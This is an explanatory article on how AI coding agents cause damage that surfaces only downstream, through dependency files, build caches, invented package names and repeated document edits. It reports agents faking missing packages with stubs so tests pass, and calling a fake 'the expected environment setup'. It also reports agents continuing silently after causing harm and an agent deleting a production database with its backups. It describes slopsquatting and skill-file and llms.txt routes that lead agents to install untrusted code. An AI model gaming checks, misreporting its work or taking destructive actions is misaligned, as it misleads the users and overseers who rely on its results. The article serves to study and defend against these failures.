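# Detecting damage by AI agents that appears only downstream

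## How an agent's change can look right and fail later

Coding agents are AI models that program by running commands and editing files, with little or no human input between steps. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. After a person types a request, a program around the model, called the harness, executes the model's commands and feeds the output back to it until the agent stops. A single session can involve hundreds of file operations and commands, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

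Besides program code, agents edit lists of outside packages, build settings, documents and data. Nearly all of these are used later, whether by the next task, by the build that turns code into a finished program, or by the customers who install that program. Whatever later uses a changed file is *downstream* of the change, and some errors surface only there. *Latent damage* is a wrong change to stored files or data that passes the checks made at the time and causes failure only when something later uses it.

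A lot of damage is obvious immediately and takes no special method to detect. In April 2026 an agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai* describes PocketOS as a platform for car rental businesses, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

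Latent damage also differs from an ordinary bug. Suppose an agent writes a function that adds sales tax twice. A test compares the total with a known figure and fails, so the agent corrects the function before the wrong version leaves its machine. With latent damage, the test passes, the agent reports success, and the person who asked for the work accepts it.

Whether a mistake becomes latent damage depends as much on the checks as on the mistake. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave setup agents projects that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The agents usually wrote a stub, a stand-in without the package's real functions. The tests passed, and the harnesses mostly marked the runs as successful. One harness, Repo2Run, counts a setup as ready once the testing tool can find and load the tests, even if none would pass. A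 stricter check would have caught the stub during setup.

The share of damage that surfaces late is hard to estimate. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware, typically because an attack had leaked credentials without any visible sign. These figures probably understate latent damage, since somebody has to notice a failure and trace it back to an agent before anybody can report it. The agents gave little warning. Among the reports that showed the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

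### From the agent's edit to the installed program

An imaginary company has a reporting service, a small Python program that reads the company's sales records every night and writes a summary. The company publishes the program as a package, which its branch offices install on their own machines. The program relies on pandas, a widely used Python library, to handle tables. Somebody then asks a coding agent to add a monthly report in Excel format.

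The agent starts in a workspace, which is a copy of the project's files on a machine that already has packages installed from earlier work. It writes the new function, runs it, reads the error, installs whatever seems to be missing and runs it again. It stops when the tests pass.

For the program to work on any other machine, the project has to list the outside packages it needs in a *dependency manifest*, a file such as requirements.txt in Python or package.json in JavaScript. For each package, the manifest gives an exact version (developers call this pinning), a range of acceptable versions, or no version, which usually means the latest compatible one. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes how a package manager, the tool that installs packages, uses the manifest. The package manager reads the file and queries a registry,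 a central store of packages such as npm or PyPI. It chooses a version of each listed package and of every further package those need, then downloads them all.

The further packages are easy to forget because nobody on the project typed their names. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a manifest that lists only pandas. Python's standard installer, pip, then fetches five more packages: numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. The set can also change between pandas releases. The current *Installation* page for pandas lists tzdata as a requirement only on Windows and on Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in web browsers.

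A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package to install, as selected by the package manager, including packages needed by other packages. It usually also records a *digest* of each one, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. The package manager generates the lockfile, and developers should not edit it by hand. Gamage and colleagues give an example from a JavaScript project, asyncapi/modelina. Its manifest requires a parsing library at "^11.1.0", which in npm's notation allows version 11.1.0 or any later release before version 12. The lockfile records version 11.1.1, the download address, and a digest. On the next installation, the package manager can use the versions in the lockfile and compare each download with its digest.

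The agent now proposes its change for review. A reviewer sees a *diff*, the lines the change adds and removes. Program code is fairly readable in this form, but lockfiles are much less so. Gamage and colleagues list limited human readability among the difficulties developers have with lockfiles.

A reviewer working from a diff can comment only on the lines it contains. The diff covers the project's own tracked files, but not packages the agent installed in its workspace or anything a build left in temporary storage. Some reviewers also approve changes without reading them. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists this among the threats the standard does not currently address.

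SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for protecting software on its way from author to user. It defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons". A change that an agent wrote and no person reviewed does not meet that definition.

After review, a build service fetches the accepted source, installs the packages, runs the build instructions and produces the *artifact*, the finished file that the company publishes. To save time, many build services keep intermediate results in a cache. Each result has a key computed from its inputs, and a later build with the same key reuses the stored result.

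A branch office then requests the reporting service from a registry by name. Each artifact's bytes stay fixed, but the publisher can attach a new artifact to that name at any time, so the same request can return a different file next month. Even after installation, the function that the agent wrote may not run for weeks.

People and programs can make checks all along this path:

| Place | Possible check |
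|---|---|
| Workspace | Run the tests; list the files that each command changed |
| Manifest and lockfile | Install and run the project on a fresh machine; look up each version in a list of known vulnerabilities |
| Review | Read the diff |
| Build | Record the source and instructions in a signed statement; build again without the cache |
| Artifact | Rebuild it from source and compare; compare it with the previous release |
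| Installation | Compare the download with the digest in the lockfile; verify the signed statement |

### Four faults in the reporting service

Any of the following four faults could occur in the agent's work on the service, and the tests in the workspace would still pass.

In fault A, the code uses a library that the agent installed locally but never listed in the manifest. The new function calls pandas to write an Excel file and stops with an error, because a plain installation of pandas leaves out the packages for Excel. The agent installs the missing package, openpyxl, and the function works. At a branch office, the service still installs, starts and writes its nightly summaries without openpyxl. It fails at the end of the month, when it tries to write the Excel file, because pandas raises the error only when a program calls the method that needs the missing package.

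Vangala and Malik call a package like this, which the program needs to run but the agent never declared, a hidden dependency. The natural way to catch one is a *clean-environment run*, which means installing and running the project on a fresh machine that has only what the project declares. For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), Vangala and Malik reset their test machines to the same 91 packages after every project, so that packages left over from one project could not help the next one run. Even a fresh machine exposes fault A only if somebody runs the Excel export on it. Their tracing method has a similar gap, because it records the packages that a program loads during one observed run and misses any that would load only in a branch the run didn't take.

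In fault B, the agent loosens an exact version to a range and leaves the project with no lockfile, so a later installation picks up an incompatible release. For example, the manifest pins pandas to 2.3.3. The agent hits a version conflict, changes the requirement to "2.3 or later", and deletes the lockfile because it no longer matches. The tests still run against 2.3.3, which is already installed in the workspace and satisfies the new range. When a branch office later installs the project on a fresh machine, it gets pandas 3.

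When pandas 3.0 came out in January 2026, Van den Bossche (2026) used *ANN*, a message to the project's mailing lists, to warn of possible breaking changes. The pandas release announcement highlights chained assignment, in which a program selects a column of a table and then changes some rows of the selection. This sometimes altered the original table in earlier versions, but it never does in 3.0. If the reporting service uses chained assignment to set refunded sales to zero, those sales now stay in the total and the summary overstates revenue. The program keeps running, so nobody is in a position to notice the error until someone compares the summary with the bank account.

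The pandas developers recommend upgrading to version 2.3 and clearing all warnings before moving to 3.0. If a project specifies an open version range and has no lockfile, an installation can skip that step without anyone deciding to.

A lockfile would have prevented fault B, but it does nothing against fault C, in which the manifest and the lockfile specify the same wrong or known-vulnerable version. Suppose the monthly report needs exchange rates from the web. The agent adds a library for web requests and chooses a release with a published security flaw. The two files agree, the digest matches, and every branch office receives the same bytes, including the flaw.

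Tests seldom reveal that an agent has chosen a dependency version with a known vulnerability, because that version usually still does what the program needs. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents chose versions with already disclosed vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the packages they added or updated, compared with 1.64% for people, though the two groups may not have been doing comparable work. A version can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as a company rule against it.

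In Fault D, the source is correct, but a contaminated build cache makes the released file differ from it. Suppose the build converts a table of tax rates into a small module and stores the module in a cache that release builds also use. The table is in a folder shared by several projects. While testing, the agent sets one rate to zero, runs a build, and then restores the right rate. If the cache key covers only the service's own files, it doesn't change when the rate does, so the release build finds a match and reuses the module with the zero rate. The diff shows none of this, so a reviewer has nothing to object to.

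Nx's *can you trust your build cache*, a post from a maker of build tools, shows how easily a cache key can miss an input. In its example, a build's configuration file imports a plugin from a directory outside the declared inputs. Editing the plugin changes the output but not the key, so one key can stand for two different artifacts. SLSA treats the problem mainly as an attack, in which someone plants a false cache entry for another build to use. Its highest build level requires identical output with or without the cache, and its draft on threats recommends a key that covers every direct or indirect input. A careless agent can also contaminate a cache, and the same rules would help against both.

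### Three checks and the questions behind them

Rebuilding from source means running the build again, preferably on somebody else's machine, and comparing the result with the published file to check whether that file matches its source.

A *provenance attestation* addresses the different question of who made an artifact and how. It is a signed statement of which build service made the artifact, from which source and by which instructions.

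*Artifact diffing* means comparing two versions of a file, package or directory to see what changed. The versions might come from before and after an agent's command, or from two consecutive releases.

Answering these questions doesn't establish whether the change is correct. The SLSA specification puts code quality outside its scope, and it notes that reproducible builds, which produce identical bytes from the same source, tools and instructions, "do not address source, dependency, or distribution threats". In fault C, a rebuild can match exactly and the attestation can be genuine even though the web library is vulnerable. A diff will show the library's new version number, but somebody still has to know that this version is vulnerable.

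## Dependency lists written by coding agents

Three of the four faults in the reporting service are in its dependency files. Fault A leaves a package off the list, fault B loosens a version requirement, and fault C picks a version with a known flaw. Researchers have measured how often agents make such mistakes and how often models name packages that don't exist. Most of the agents they tested date from 2025, and some of the most striking numbers mean less than they seem to.

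### Running the project on a bare machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Malik and two colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to three 2025 agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forty prompts asked for a program in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java. The programs were ordinary, such as web scrapers, data analysis scripts and servers. Every prompt asked for a complete dependency list with versions and told the agent to make the project fully reproducible on a clean machine. The researchers then installed only what the list named, ran the program, and counted the project as a failure if it needed any help.

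Of the 300 projects, 205 ran, or 68.3%. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Fifty came from bugs such as wrong file paths and uninitialised variables, and another 16 projects were too malformed to attempt. So about 3% of all projects failed because the agent left a package off its list. The rate is probably higher in everyday work, because these agents started from scratch and were firmly instructed to give a complete list. An agent in a workspace that has collected packages for months has many more it could rely on without noticing.

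Vangala and Malik published a larger follow-up in October 2026, with 50 new tasks, C++ as a fourth language, and 600 projects from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist. They don't give the exact model versions. When a project failed, they pasted the error message back to the agent and let it try again, up to ten times. The share of projects that ran at the first attempt often looks nothing like the earlier results:

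| Agent and language | 2025 projects | 2026 projects, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Python | 80% | 86% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 60% | 96% |
| Claude Code, Java | 80% | 18% |
| Codex, Python | 88% | 88% |
| Codex, JavaScript | 54% | 88% |
| Gemini, Python | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini, JavaScript | 71% | 84% |

The tasks changed between the two tests, the models presumably did too, and the later prompt required more, so the drop in Claude Code's Java success rate doesn't show that it got worse at writing Java. The agent now had to list indirect packages as well and pin every package to an exact version. For each one, it could name a release that doesn't exist or that conflicts with the other packages. Projects with longer lists failed more often at the first attempt in Python, Java and C++, though the correlations are modest, and harder tasks may need more packages. Whatever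 the cause, a success rate from one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another.

The repairs went much better. After up to ten rounds, between 94% and 100% of projects ran, whatever the agent and language, and most repairs took no more than three rounds.

### What the 13.5 to 1 ratio counts

The 2025 study also produced a more alarming figure. On average, the projects used 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had declared. To get this number, the researchers sorted packages into three layers:

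- *Claimed* dependencies are the packages that the agent lists in the manifest.
- *Working* dependencies are the claimed ones plus any that the researchers had to add before the program would run.
- *Runtime* dependencies are everything present in the end, including packages that other packages need.

The agent's mistakes cause the gap between the claimed and working layers, while the gap between the working and runtime layers comes mostly from how package managers work.

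One project from the study shows how much the two gaps differ in size. An agent wrote a machine learning program and claimed three packages: scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib. The code also imported numpy, which brings the working layer to four. When the program ran, it loaded 52. The agent had therefore left 49 packages undeclared, but only numpy was an omission. The other 48 were loaded because other packages needed them, and developers aren't expected to list those in a manifest because a lockfile records them.

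Across the whole study, too, agents' omissions explain less than 1% of the gap between the packages projects declare and the packages they use. The researchers describe a typical project as declaring 3 packages and using 37, a gap of 34. Their breakdown by agent and language shows 13 projects missing one package each, or about 0.04 missing packages per project. Elsewhere they report that 13% of projects were missing one to three packages, or about 0.2 per project.

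The ratio is uncertain. It is the plain average of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, yet a chart in the same paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5 for what seems to be the same quantity. The researchers watched programs run to get the Python measurements, but for the other two languages they counted what the package manager had installed. In the 2026 follow-up, the ratio of installed to declared packages was 2.06 for Python, 3.97 for Java and 11.40 for JavaScript. The follow-up's prompt asked agents to list indirect packages too, and a longer list lowers the ratio without changing what gets installed.

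The 48 packages still carry some risk. Unless a lockfile fixes their versions, nobody has chosen which versions get installed, and a vulnerability check that reads only the manifest would cover 3 of the 52 packages. The missing numpy is also slightly more serious than it looks, because running the program in a clean environment today can't expose this kind of omission. Installing pandas also installs numpy, so the program would work until a later pandas release stopped requiring it, much as pandas now requires tzdata only on some systems.

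In the follow-up, Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on the same tasks, each time in a new conversation, and the three runs never declared the same set of packages for any task in any language. For a Python task, the three lists together named 5.5 packages on average, of which 0.2 appeared in all three. A team that regenerates a project instead of editing it can therefore rely very little on an earlier approval of the dependency list. Claude Code also declared at least one outside package 91.8% of the time on tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the language's built-in library.

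### Why a fresh machine exposes a missing package

In fault A, the Excel export needs openpyxl, which the agent installed earlier in the session but never listed in requirements.txt. When the export runs, Python looks for openpyxl in certain folders and doesn't check requirements.txt. In the agent's workspace, openpyxl is in one of those folders, so the test passes. Rerunning the test there, or adding more like it, won't reveal the missing entry.

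On a fresh machine, the installer adds only the packages listed in the manifest and their dependencies to those folders. Here that means pandas and the packages it needs, so the export fails with the same error the branch office would have seen at the end of the month.

This happened on a larger scale in the C++ projects in the 2026 study. Vangala and Malik's containers had little besides a compiler and build tools. Claude Code failed on its first attempt at 32 of the 50 C++ tasks, and 28 of those failures occurred because the agent had assumed that a system library, such as OpenSSL, was installed. It fixed all 28 once the error message identified the missing library. Many of these projects would have built without errors on a developer's machine that already had the libraries.

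Scanning code for missing imports takes less compute than running it, but it is a poor substitute. Matter cites a comparison by the developers of SetupX, a harness whose agents set up projects. In it, 90% of repositories passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load inside the container.

A serious weakness of clean-environment runs is that an agent can respond to a failure by writing a stub for the missing package instead of declaring it. Vangala and Malik chose tasks that needed no outside services or credentials, so an honest repair was normally possible. An honest repair was impossible in Matter's projects, because the agent had no way to get the missing package. After each run, Matter started a new container from the state the agent had left, cut off the network and ran the tests. With no safeguards, the tests passed in all 16 runs with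 the model Qwen3.5-Plus and in all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which means that every agent had cheated. This test is less strict than a true clean-environment run, because the new container keeps whatever the agent installed, but a stub saved among the project's own files would pass the strict version too.

Forbidding stubs reduced fabrication but did not stop it. When Matter added a rule against them to SetupX's prompt, Qwen3.5-Plus still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 16 without the rule. In one log, the agent cites the rule and then, in the same step, describes its fake package as "the expected environment setup".

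The best results came from combining a direct rule, a tool for reporting that setup is impossible, and an automatic end to the run once the agent used that tool. With all three, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. These are small samples from two projects that were impossible to set up, and the fix didn't transfer easily. In the harness Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended with passing tests until Matter also replaced the harness's original prompt, which kept pushing the agent to pass them. It seems wise, then, to have something other than the agent do the final clean run, and to accept "this can't be installed" as an answer.

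### Versions with known flaws

A fresh machine installs whatever version the manifest lists, so a clean-environment run does not detect fault C. Detecting it requires looking up the version in a vulnerability database. Singla and colleagues did this after the fact for 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). Agents made 53,277 of the changes and people made the rest. The researchers counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was already public when the pull request was submitted.

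| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices of a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Bad choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixes minus bad choices) | −98 | +1,316 |

A major upgrade, such as the move from pandas 2 to pandas 3, changes the first number of the version, which is how developers warn that existing code may break. Agents chose vulnerable versions more often, and their bad choices tended to be harder to undo.

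Agents' net effect on vulnerabilities was worse than people's by 1,414, mostly because agents fixed 1,149 fewer. They introduced only 265 more. Whether somebody fixes old vulnerabilities depends a great deal on whether anyone asked them to. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had the same tasks or constraints, and they offer the human figures only as context. The work may well have differed, since people made nearly ten dependency changes per pull request and agents made fewer than two. If many of the human pull requests were routine upgrades of all dependencies, we would expect people to have a large positive total. The comparison of 2.46% with 1.64% depends less on how many fixes each group made, but it could also reflect different tasks or constraints.

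Agents may make these bad choices because models repeat the version numbers that were common in their training data. Chen, of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, found that one widely used coding model, which the lab doesn't name, almost always listed releases from 2023 or earlier when it wrote Python web projects. In one experiment, an agent using this model built and deployed a web application with an outdated component whose critical SQL injection flaw would let an attacker read the database. Old versions would also help explain the major upgrades, since the patched release may be several major versions newer. Chen's post promotes the lab's own plugin for catching such problems, and results from a single model can't establish that training data is the cause.

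Fault C is easy to catch by machine. An automatic lookup at the moment of the edit could have flagged all 924 of the agents' vulnerable choices, since the flaws were public. It could also have suggested a replacement for most of them, because a patched version already existed for 86.58% (about 800) when the pull request was submitted. A flagged version isn't always dangerous, because the project may never call the flawed part, but the lookup takes so little effort that this hardly matters.

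Relying on reviewers would be riskier. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, looked at agents' pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and its deployment files. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% of these were merged without outside review. They didn't study dependency manifests separately, but there is no obvious reason manifests would get closer attention than deployment files.

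### Do agents add many packages or hardly any?

Twist and Zhang (2026) report much less worrying results in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Only 345 of the 26,760 agent pull requests they examined (1.3%) added a new dependency, and agents gave a version for 75.0% of the packages they added. Singla and colleagues, meanwhile, classed 45% of agents' dependency changes as additions.

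These percentages have different denominators. Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of all pull requests, most of which don't change a manifest. The 45% is a share of changes to manifests, so it can be high even if such changes are rare. One pull request can also contain many additions. The 345 pull requests in Twist and Zhang's sample added 2,128 packages, an average of about six each, and a few set up new projects and added many packages at once.

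The samples also differ, although both teams drew on AIDev-pop, a collection of 33,596 agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects. Singla and colleagues used all of it and covered seven package ecosystems. Twist and Zhang kept four languages (counting JavaScript under TypeScript), ignored lockfiles, and didn't count updates or removals.

Even so, the two studies' counts are not fully consistent. Forty-five percent of 53,277 changes is roughly 24,000 additions, more than ten times what Twist and Zhang counted. Leaving out some languages could explain part of the gap, and the rest may come from how each team's software identified dependencies in the changed lines. Twist and Zhang found only 9 pull requests out of 7,480 in TypeScript and JavaScript that added a package, which seems very few for languages whose developers add packages often. The 1.3% is probably best treated as a low estimate.

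The 75.0% figure is also limited evidence about fault B. It covers packages, not pull requests, and it varies from 46.9% in C# to 100% in TypeScript and Go. More importantly, Twist and Zhang counted any version constraint, including open-ended ones such as "1.0 or later", so the loosened pandas requirement in fault B would have counted as good practice.

These pull requests are fairly old, since the collection ends on August 1, 2025, according to *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026). Most of them also came from one product. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) attributes 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests to OpenAI Codex and only 459 to Claude Code. Repeating either count on newer data won't be simple. A later version of AIDev reaches March 2026, but Soualhi and Suleiman found that the lists of changed files were missing for 65.64%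 of that month's pull requests, because GitHub doesn't supply them for very large changes.

### Package names that nobody has registered

Models sometimes make up package names. Usually the registry has no package under that name, so the installation fails and the agent sees the error. The mistake becomes latent damage when a stranger registers the name, because the installation then succeeds and the stranger decides what code runs. Security researchers call this kind of attack slopsquatting.

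The newest rates come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that commercial models invented 5.2% of package names on average and open models 21.7%. Open models seem to have caught up, if DeepSeek is typical of the best of them. The lowest rate for any model has barely changed, from 3.59% to 3.63%.

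Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, of 4.6% to 6.1%. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed a common type of false positive. Python packages often have one name for installing and another for importing. For instance, programmers install opencv-python but write "import cv2" in their code. Treating every import as a package name therefore causes some real packages to be counted as invented.

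These rates are for single answers from models, and Churilov didn't test agents that can look names up. An agent that tries to install an invented package immediately finds out that it doesn't exist, so fewer invented names should remain in its finished work. But an agent that only writes the manifest doesn't get this feedback, and TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* includes an example of a coding agent inventing a name.

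Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that developers can run on their own computers. Even after a retry, their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to produce an answer free of suspicious names for 0% to 10% of routine coding requests and 40% to 73% of prompts designed to bait it. Chen's unnamed model invented names up to 40% of the time when the request was unusual, such as one for components to improve a website's visual effects.

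Raj and Sahu found that the obvious defence, checking whether a name exists in the registry, would have missed half of the 179 names their detector flagged, because those names were already on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which overstates the problem somewhat. Of the 90 flags on existing names, 36 were for "pil", and "PIL" is how Python programs import the real package Pillow. At least 54 of the 90 flags were for import names of this kind, so much of the flagged code may have been correct. The danger comes when a person or an agent sees the import, assumes that the package has the same name, and installs whatever is registered under it.

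Churilov followed 2,282 package names that models had invented, and strangers registered packages under 25 of them within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov had also accidentally published a list of names, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts attackers. Publication had no visible effect, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a large effect. Even at a registration rate of about 1%, the risk could be serious because attackers don't pick names at random. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one well-chosen registration could reach users of several companies' models. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed.

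Chen tested a harmless version of the attack by registering a package with no executable code under a name that the unnamed model often invented. Chen counted more than 500 downloads in 20 days, excluding automatic copies by mirror servers. The download statistics don't show how many came from agents.

An invented name can also spread from one agent to another through written instructions. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces the nonexistent npm package "react-codeshift" through skill files, which are instructions that agents load for particular tasks. The files told agents to run the package with npx, a tool that offers to download anything it can't find locally. Callahan (2026), in *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack*, puts the spread at 237 repositories in January 2026. An agent that follows such a file can request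 the package without inventing the name itself.

A reputable company's own documentation can also lead coding agents to install untrusted code. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, September 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at an Israeli startup. They scanned 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt files, which present a site's documentation for AI models. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when executed. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that Claude, Codex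 and Hermes (an agent from Nous Research) were involved.

It is unclear how many AI systems read these files. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) cites log data showing that AI crawlers rarely request them, and a June 2025 remark by Google's John Mueller that no AI system was using them. But a crawler that collects pages in bulk behaves differently from an agent that looks up a vendor's instructions during a task. A few dozen machines did install the test packages, which shows that the route works but not how often agents take it.

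Running the program in a clean environment does not protect against this once a stranger has registered the package name. The fresh machine installs the stranger's package like any other, and the program may work if the package also does what the agent expected. As in fault C, the lockfile then only ensures that every branch office gets the same bad copy.

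## Errors that build up over repeated edits

Agents often build on their own earlier work, such as a document edited yesterday or a function written an hour ago, and any errors in that work carry over into the next step. Two experiments from 2026 measured what happens over many such steps when nobody corrects the model. Microsoft researchers had models edit the same documents 20 times in a row, and Tencent researchers had coding agents extend the same piece of software in up to ten stages.

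### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

In April 2026, a team at Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how well models preserve a document through a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, Python programs and music notation, with about six real examples of each. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than an English word).

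Grading a complicated edit usually takes an expert, who has to work out what the right result would have been. The researchers avoided this by using only edits that another edit can reverse. In one task described by VentureBeat, the model splits a ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger. If the model does both steps properly, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write an answer key.

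Here is a made-up ledger with four entries:

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Train tickets | Travel | 84.00 |
| 5 March | Printer paper | Office | 12.50 |
| 9 March | Hotel | Travel | 140.00 |
| 12 March | Desk lamp | Office | 31.00 |

One round trip goes as follows:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to make one file per category. It writes a travel file and an office file with two entries each.
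2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives the two files and an instruction to merge them in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

If the model miscopies the 140.00 hotel bill as 104.00 in the first step, nothing in the travel file shows the error, so the second session copies the wrong amount and the merged ledger is 36.00 short. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether they are doing a forward or a backward step.

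To compare the documents, the researchers wrote a parser for each kind, a program that turns text into structured data. For a ledger, this would be a list of entries with a date, an item, a category and an amount. A second program then scores how similar the two structures are. If every entry counts equally, the merged ledger scores 75%, because one entry in four is wrong. An ordinary text comparison would rate the two ledgers as nearly identical, since only two digits have changed places. It would also lower the score if the model wrote 84 instead of 84.00, which makes no difference to an accountant.

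All this takes work, so the researchers checked whether a general-purpose method could replace the parsers. The best substitute was asking GPT-5.4 to rate how similar the two documents were. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores, but only 0.47 among documents of about the right length, where the damage can't be detected from large amounts of missing text. Models used as judges tended to give scores that were too high, because a damaged document can look very much like the original. The parsers aren't perfect either, and the researchers had to fix some that rejected correct results. Still, the findings suggest that a quick review by a second model could miss damage in the first one's edits.

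To simulate a long job, the researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 edits in all. Each document had between five and ten pairs of edits, and the model cycled through them. Each edit started from the output of the previous one, and the model also received a few documents on similar subjects that it didn't need.

### Where the missing quarter went

The 19 models lost half the content on average by the end, according to VentureBeat. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 25% on average.

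A test with a single round trip would have given little hint of this. These are the scores of four OpenAI models, where 100% means that the document came back intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 68.3% |

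The oldest and newest models are about 5 points apart after one round trip and 22 points apart after ten.

Most individual documents got worse in sudden drops, although these averages suggest a slow decline. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused between 80% and 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. About 45% of the runs with GPT-5.4 and 62% of those with Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical failure in 20 edits. The better models had fewer critical failures, and had them later, but they weren't much better at avoiding small errors. Early spot checks are therefore misleading, because someone who reads the first three results carefully and finds no errors may stop checking just before the fourth edit ruins a tenth of the document.

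The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Deleted content made up at least 70% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of their loss was content that was present but wrong. A reader might notice that a ledger has shrunk from 40 entries to 25, but two swapped digits in a hotel bill are much harder to spot. So although better models do less damage overall, a larger share of it is latent.

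Python was the exception. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification the researchers published in May 2026, puts the average loss for Python at under 1%. Python was the only kind of document on which most models scored at least 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for this sort of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold on only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. The researchers think models do best in areas where a computer can check the answers, because those areas are easy to train on. The Python result is partly reassuring for coding agents, since it shows that models can rearrange Python with little damage, but a software project also contains settings, data and documentation.

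The four OpenAI models' final scores dropped by an average of 6 points when the researchers let them read, write and delete files and run Python. Running code could have helped, since a short script can move ledger entries without the model retyping any amounts. But Laban told VentureBeat that the models couldn't write reliable programs on the spot for so many formats, and when a program didn't work, they rewrote whole files. Laban recommends narrow tools built for one format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The drop was only about 3 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 8 or 9 for the older two, so it may well have disappeared in newer models.

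Larger documents were damaged much more. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4's final score was 91% for documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% for documents of 10,000. Removing the extra documents on similar subjects from the main test raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### Does this apply to the agents people use?

Microsoft, in its clarification, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. The researchers used a simplified harness, and they warn against treating it as representative of finished products, many of which add specialised tools, automatic checks and human oversight. They also didn't measure whether the models did the tasks well or whether users would be satisfied. These are reasonable points, but Microsoft sells such products and gives no figures in the post for how much the extra checks help.

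The age of the models matters more. The newest in the test, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7% on the same test, so in 16 months OpenAI's models went from losing most of the content to losing a little over a quarter. Laban expects models to reach near-perfect scores soon if this continues. The 25% figure is probably already out of date. I expect the problem of errors building up over repeated edits to last longer, since a model with one bad step in 200 would still look flawless in a short trial.

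### Adding to a feature in stages

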